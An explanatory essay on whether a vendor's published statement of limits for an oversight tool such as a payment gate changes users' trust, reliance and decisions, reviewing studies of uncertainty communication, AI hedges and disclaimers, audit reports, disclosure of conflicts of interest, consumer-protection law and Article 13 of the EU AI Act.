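Suppose the payment gate's vendor replaces the slogan "verified safe payments" with its narrower claim and the five non-claims. A clerk who reads them might trust the gate less, rely on it less or make better decisions, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, the clerk could say in a survey that the gate has limits and still approve every payment without opening an invoice.

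Researchers distinguish *stated trust* (what people report), *reliance* (how far they act on a system's output), and the accuracy of people's decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured whether people had become suspicious or tried to check. When a warning fails, studies that measure only reliance can't show whether people ignored it or read it and didn't know what to check.

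### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A vendor may fear that admitting limits will put buyers off. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In one, participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw only that figure, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others also read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

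The table pools the four online experiments and shows, in standard deviations, how far each format moved people's ratings compared with no mention of uncertainty.

| Rating | Numerical range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust very little. The sentence may have reduced it more because readers had to imagine how wrong the figure could be. In the fifth experiment, which used a live article on the BBC News website, a range made the number seem slightly more uncertain but did not detectably change trust.

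These results should reassure an honest vendor, but they don't show that stating limits corrects trust, which would need to fall if buyers trust the gate too much. The experiments also measured only what people reported, and nobody had to make a decision using the numbers. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range, readers did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. They noticed some uncertainty but seemed to take in little about how much.

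### When a language model hedges

Experiments with AI advice can measure decisions as well as opinions. In an early experiment, described in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine. The researchers had chosen these answers so that half were wrong. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", regardless of whether they were right.

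| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" on half its answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The hedges reduced reliance and improved accuracy, but when the AI was wrong they undid slightly less than half of the damage. Their effect on stated trust was less consistent. People's confidence in the AI's answers fell from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5, and their wish to use the system also fell, but their belief that it was trustworthy hardly changed. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, none of which differed significantly from the unhedged AI in statistical tests.

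Hedging helped partly because this AI was wrong so often. Among people who saw the impersonal wording, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. At those rates, hedging an answer improves accuracy on average only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. Kim and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, so the threshold is rough. It still suggests that putting a warning on every answer can do harm when most of the answers are correct.

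How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on how it words its uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's".

More recent experiments have been less encouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested an AI that marked the individual words it was unsure of. People agreed with it more often than with the same AI without marks (73.0% against 67.4%). Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the marks did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, so they had noticed its uncertainty. But explaining that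 uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor the reliance they reported.

### Fixed disclaimers

The vendor's non-claims resemble a fixed disclaimer more than these hedges, because their wording is the same for every payment. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the best-known disclaimer of this kind on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

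This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students gave the advice only about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments, so there was little excess trust for a warning to remove. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, obtained a better result in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from a language model and could change their answers. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the results were:

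| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed bad advice | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62 |

The disclaimer improved the ratio significantly in one task (p = 0.04) but not in the bean task, and final answers were no more accurate in either. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on two tasks, so one result at this level could be due to chance. They doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Their participants took about ten minutes, but a clerk might see the same non-claim for years.

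The best result for a general warning comes from research on political persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings cut the AI's effect on people's attitudes and beliefs by 48%. General and specific warnings did not differ significantly in their effect. But people who changed their minds less weren't necessarily better informed, since they may also have resisted true arguments.

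Blanchard and colleagues, whose review appeared before the political experiments, concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They found it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail. In one study they describe, this helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three fields.

People's experience with a tool may affect their trust more than any of these statements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. A clerk who has watched the gate handle 183 payments without trouble may therefore give little weight to a sentence about forged invoices. One of Evolv's school customers similarly dismissed the FTC's report.

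### What happened when auditors explained their limits

Auditors of company accounts have faced this problem for decades. The *audit expectation gap* is the difference between what auditors do and what the public expects of them. For example, many people expect an audit to uncover any fraud. A revised international standard, ISA 700, was meant to narrow the gap by adding explanations of the auditor's and the managers' responsibilities to the audit report.

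In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), Gold, Gronewold and Pott tested these explanations on German auditors and users of financial statements. Everyone read a summary of a firm's accounts, then either an audit report with the explanations or only the auditor's opinion. The two groups' views of the auditor's responsibilities differed strongly, and the explanations did not narrow the gap.

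Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing non-claims, because it studied a document that tells professional readers what an assurance covers. But it is a single experiment in one country, and it measured readers' beliefs rather than their actions.

ACCA, an accountancy body, acknowledges that the audit expectation gap has not closed and divides it into a knowledge gap, a performance gap and an evolution gap. Explanations can help only with the knowledge gap, where the public misunderstands what auditors do. They can't help with the performance gap, where auditors fall short of their own standards, or the evolution gap, where the public reasonably wants audits to do more. Similarly, if buyers need a gate that detects forged invoices, telling them more clearly that this one doesn't will correct their beliefs without meeting their need.

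### Disclosure that frees the adviser

Stating limits could also change how the vendor behaves, possibly for the worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who earned more when their clients overestimated a value. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this conflict of interest. The clients made some allowance for the bias, but not enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off.

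Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may feel that misleading a client is more acceptable once the client has been warned, and they may exaggerate further because they expect the client to give their advice less weight. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

Clients may also comply with advice they distrust. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*) found that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because clients now knew that refusing would deny the adviser a benefit. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this pressure and made the disclosure look like a success.

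Other experiments have produced different results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and social norms reduced the harm in some of them, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers reputations to protect and still concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

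The findings about advisers apply to vendors more readily than the findings about clients apply to buyers. A vendor that has published its limits might feel freer to exaggerate in a sales meeting because the correction is on file. But a statement of limits can tell buyers what to do about them. A clerk who reads "We do not show that an invoice is genuine. Phone the supplier" can follow that instruction, whereas a client who learns that an adviser is biased still doesn't know how much to subtract from the estimate.

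### Three ways a non-claim can fail

A non-claim can become boilerplate that nobody reads. This is likely if the same sentence appears on every receipt, and almost certain if it reads like the software licences that people accept without opening.

A list of non-claims can also be so long that readers can't tell which ones matter most. Suppose the vendor publishes fifty non-claims and lists forged invoices 37th, between daylight saving time and unsupported currencies. A buyer who reads all fifty still can't tell which one could cost $4,800. Bo and colleagues cite research showing that people don't engage with explanations that take more effort than the task itself. None of the experiments above varied the length of a list, so they don't show how many non-claims are too many.

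Finally, a disclaimer can contradict the headline, as when a vendor advertises "verified safe payments" but states that it makes no claim about forged invoices. Many people will read only the headline, and a better-worded disclaimer would not help them, so the vendor has to change the headline.

### When a disclaimer is too weak in law

Consumer-protection law treats contradictory disclaimers in much the same way. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, accurate information in the body of an advertisement may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may look only at the headline. The FTC's later guidance on online advertising allows a disclosure to qualify a claim, but not to correct a false one. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an advertisement can mislead through its overall presentation even if every fact in it is correct.

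A disclaimer is therefore likely to be too weak if consumers will probably miss it, fail to understand it or find that it contradicts the main claim. These rules mainly protect consumers, so a company that buys a payment gate may have to rely on its contract or on separate rules about advertising to businesses.

Providing correct information separately may not be enough either. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline had the right information elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal still held it responsible. The case concerned a misleading answer, not a disclaimer, and a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. Even so, a page of non-claims may not protect a vendor from liability for what its sales chatbot tells a customer.

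### Who should carry the risk?

One view is that a clearly stated limit lets the relying party decide how to handle the remaining risk. The vendor can't know how much fraud a buyer faces or what checks it already makes. Once the buyer knows that receipts don't cover forged invoices, it can phone suppliers, buy insurance or accept the risk. A vendor that had to guarantee everything would either charge far more or sell nothing.

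The opposing view is that such statements shift risk onto people who can't act on it. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study suspected this, and one guessed that the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". The buyer's finance director may be able to act on such a statement, but a clerk with sixty payments to approve has no time to phone anyone to check. A supplier whose payment went to a fraudster may never have seen the statement.

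Both views are right about different readers. A reader who knows about a limit and has another way to check still needs the time and authority to do it. Telling the clerk to phone suppliers is reasonable only if the company also gives the clerk fewer approvals to handle. It is never reasonable to ask a buyer to find flaws in code that only the vendor can inspect.

Courts seem to draw a similar line in the cases that Blanchard and colleagues describe. The airline could not leave its customer to work out which part of its website was right. But courts have punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented, because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job.

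### What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

For some AI systems, stating limits will become a legal duty. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them
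- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people
- the measures for human oversight, including help with interpreting the output

These duties do not apply yet. The EU originally set them to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved most high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade body Leaseurope reports that the date for systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028.

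Article 13 requires a statement of the limits on a system's performance, which is not quite the same as the limits on what its evidence establishes. A provider could state the system's accuracy correctly without explaining that the test cases were unlike the customer's. The instructions go to *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, not to everyone affected by it. A job applicant would not receive the instructions for the software that ranked their application, so other rules have to protect people in that position. A gate that checks payments to suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so its vendor would be publishing the gate's limits by choice.

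### Wording, placement and audience

None of these experiments tested people who use monitors, gates or receipts. They involved medical questions, logic puzzles, statistics and audit reports, so they support only limited advice about oversight tools.

Where the vendor has a number, it should give a range. "The gate may miss up to 7% of attacks like those we tested" is more useful than "there is some uncertainty", and the experiments with statistics suggest that it would reduce trust less. Calling the number "estimated" is not enough, since van der Bles and colleagues found that this word alone did not make readers see a number as more uncertain. The review by Blanchard and colleagues also supports naming specific gaps, as the vendor's five non-claims do. However, general warnings worked just as well in the political experiments, which counts against treating this as a firm rule.

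The evidence on where to state limits is poor. The hedges that improved accuracy were part of the answer, while the warning that failed was a standing notice, but the two experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, so placement may not explain the different results. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared small print, bold print and a banner at the top in a survey of 52 people, and found no significant difference in how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. That question was a weak measure, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw the banner (3.26). Putting "Phone the supplier" beside the approve button is sensible because the clerk needs it there, but this is untested.

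A warning can't reduce excess trust in readers who are already sceptical, as the medical students were. It can also increase trust, as it did for some of Todkar's participants, who took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. A vendor should therefore test its non-claims on the clerks and auditors who will use them, and measure both how many forged invoices they catch and how much they say they trust the gate.
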